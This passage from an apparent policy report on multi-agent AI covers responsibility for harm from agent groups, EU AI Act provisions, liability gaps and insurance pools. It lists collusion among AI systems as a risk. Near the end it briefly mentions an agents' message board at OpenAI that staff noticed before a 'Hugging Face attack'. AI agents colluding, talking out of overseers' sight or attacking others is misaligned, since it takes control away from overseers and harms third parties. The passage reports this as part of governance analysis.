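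However, groups can change abruptly. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, a modest increase in the majority's influence could make a divided group unanimous. A habit that takes months to form will not show up in a two-week stage. If the firm changes the model while adding agents, it will not know which change caused a problem.

### Who answers for the result

Suppose the six website agents agree on a wrong diagnosis, and the repair takes the site down for a day. Each agent acted reasonably given the information it had. An agent cannot pay compensation, so a person or company has to take responsibility for the result. When one firm runs all the agents, it can take responsibility for the whole group. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which can hold a company liable as a single entity instead of holding its employees liable individually.

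Oversight is much harder when the agents have different owners. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms where an agent picks up strategies from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user. If the agent then causes harm, nobody may be able to trace the harm to any one person's choices. A crowd of agents on a platform also lacks the legal identity and assets that a company has.

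The European Union's AI Act has no separate definition of an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, and that it divides duties between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses the system. Three of the provisions they discuss bear on interacting agents:

- Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.
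- The code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models asks providers to look for emergent properties, and to test models as parts of larger systems with tools. It lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk. Following the code is voluntary, but providers that do so benefit from a presumption that they comply with the Act.
- Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, applies when a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That company takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must share documentation, known failures and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way.

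These rules leave large gaps. Article 15(4) covers only high-risk systems, such as some of those used in courts or education, so it would probably not apply to the website agents. Under draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, and a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough. But the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The code mentions collusion, but it applies to model providers, who cannot foresee every group their customers will build.

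*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and Smith, 2026) argues that high-risk agent systems cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is the most important conclusion for designers who want open-ended behaviour. The paper recommends that providers begin with a complete list of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Such a list is close to the legible scope that Hyland and colleagues want for safety reasons.

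*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the Act's definitions give no clear framework for deciding who is liable for the emergent behaviour of agent systems. The criticism is fair, but the Act is mainly a safety regulation, and victims seeking compensation have to rely largely on other laws. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, can count as a product for no-fault liability, which means a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The victim would still have to connect the harm to a defective product, which is difficult if every agent worked as intended and the harm came from their combination.

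The EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models only on August 2, 2026, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, explains that the code requires each model provider to decide who within the organisation oversees a systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. Clearly assigned responsibility might have helped at OpenAI, where staff saw signs of the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack.

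Responsibilities within one company do not determine who pays when agents from several companies cause harm together. The operator of a shared platform could settle this in advance by making every agent's owner contribute to an insurance pool, which could compensate victims before anyone had worked out which agent was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues would base premiums on risk, so that owners of poorly controlled agents paid more or could not join at all. To set those premiums, insurers would need to estimate how often groups of agents cause harm, but most experiments so far have too few runs to give a reliable figure.
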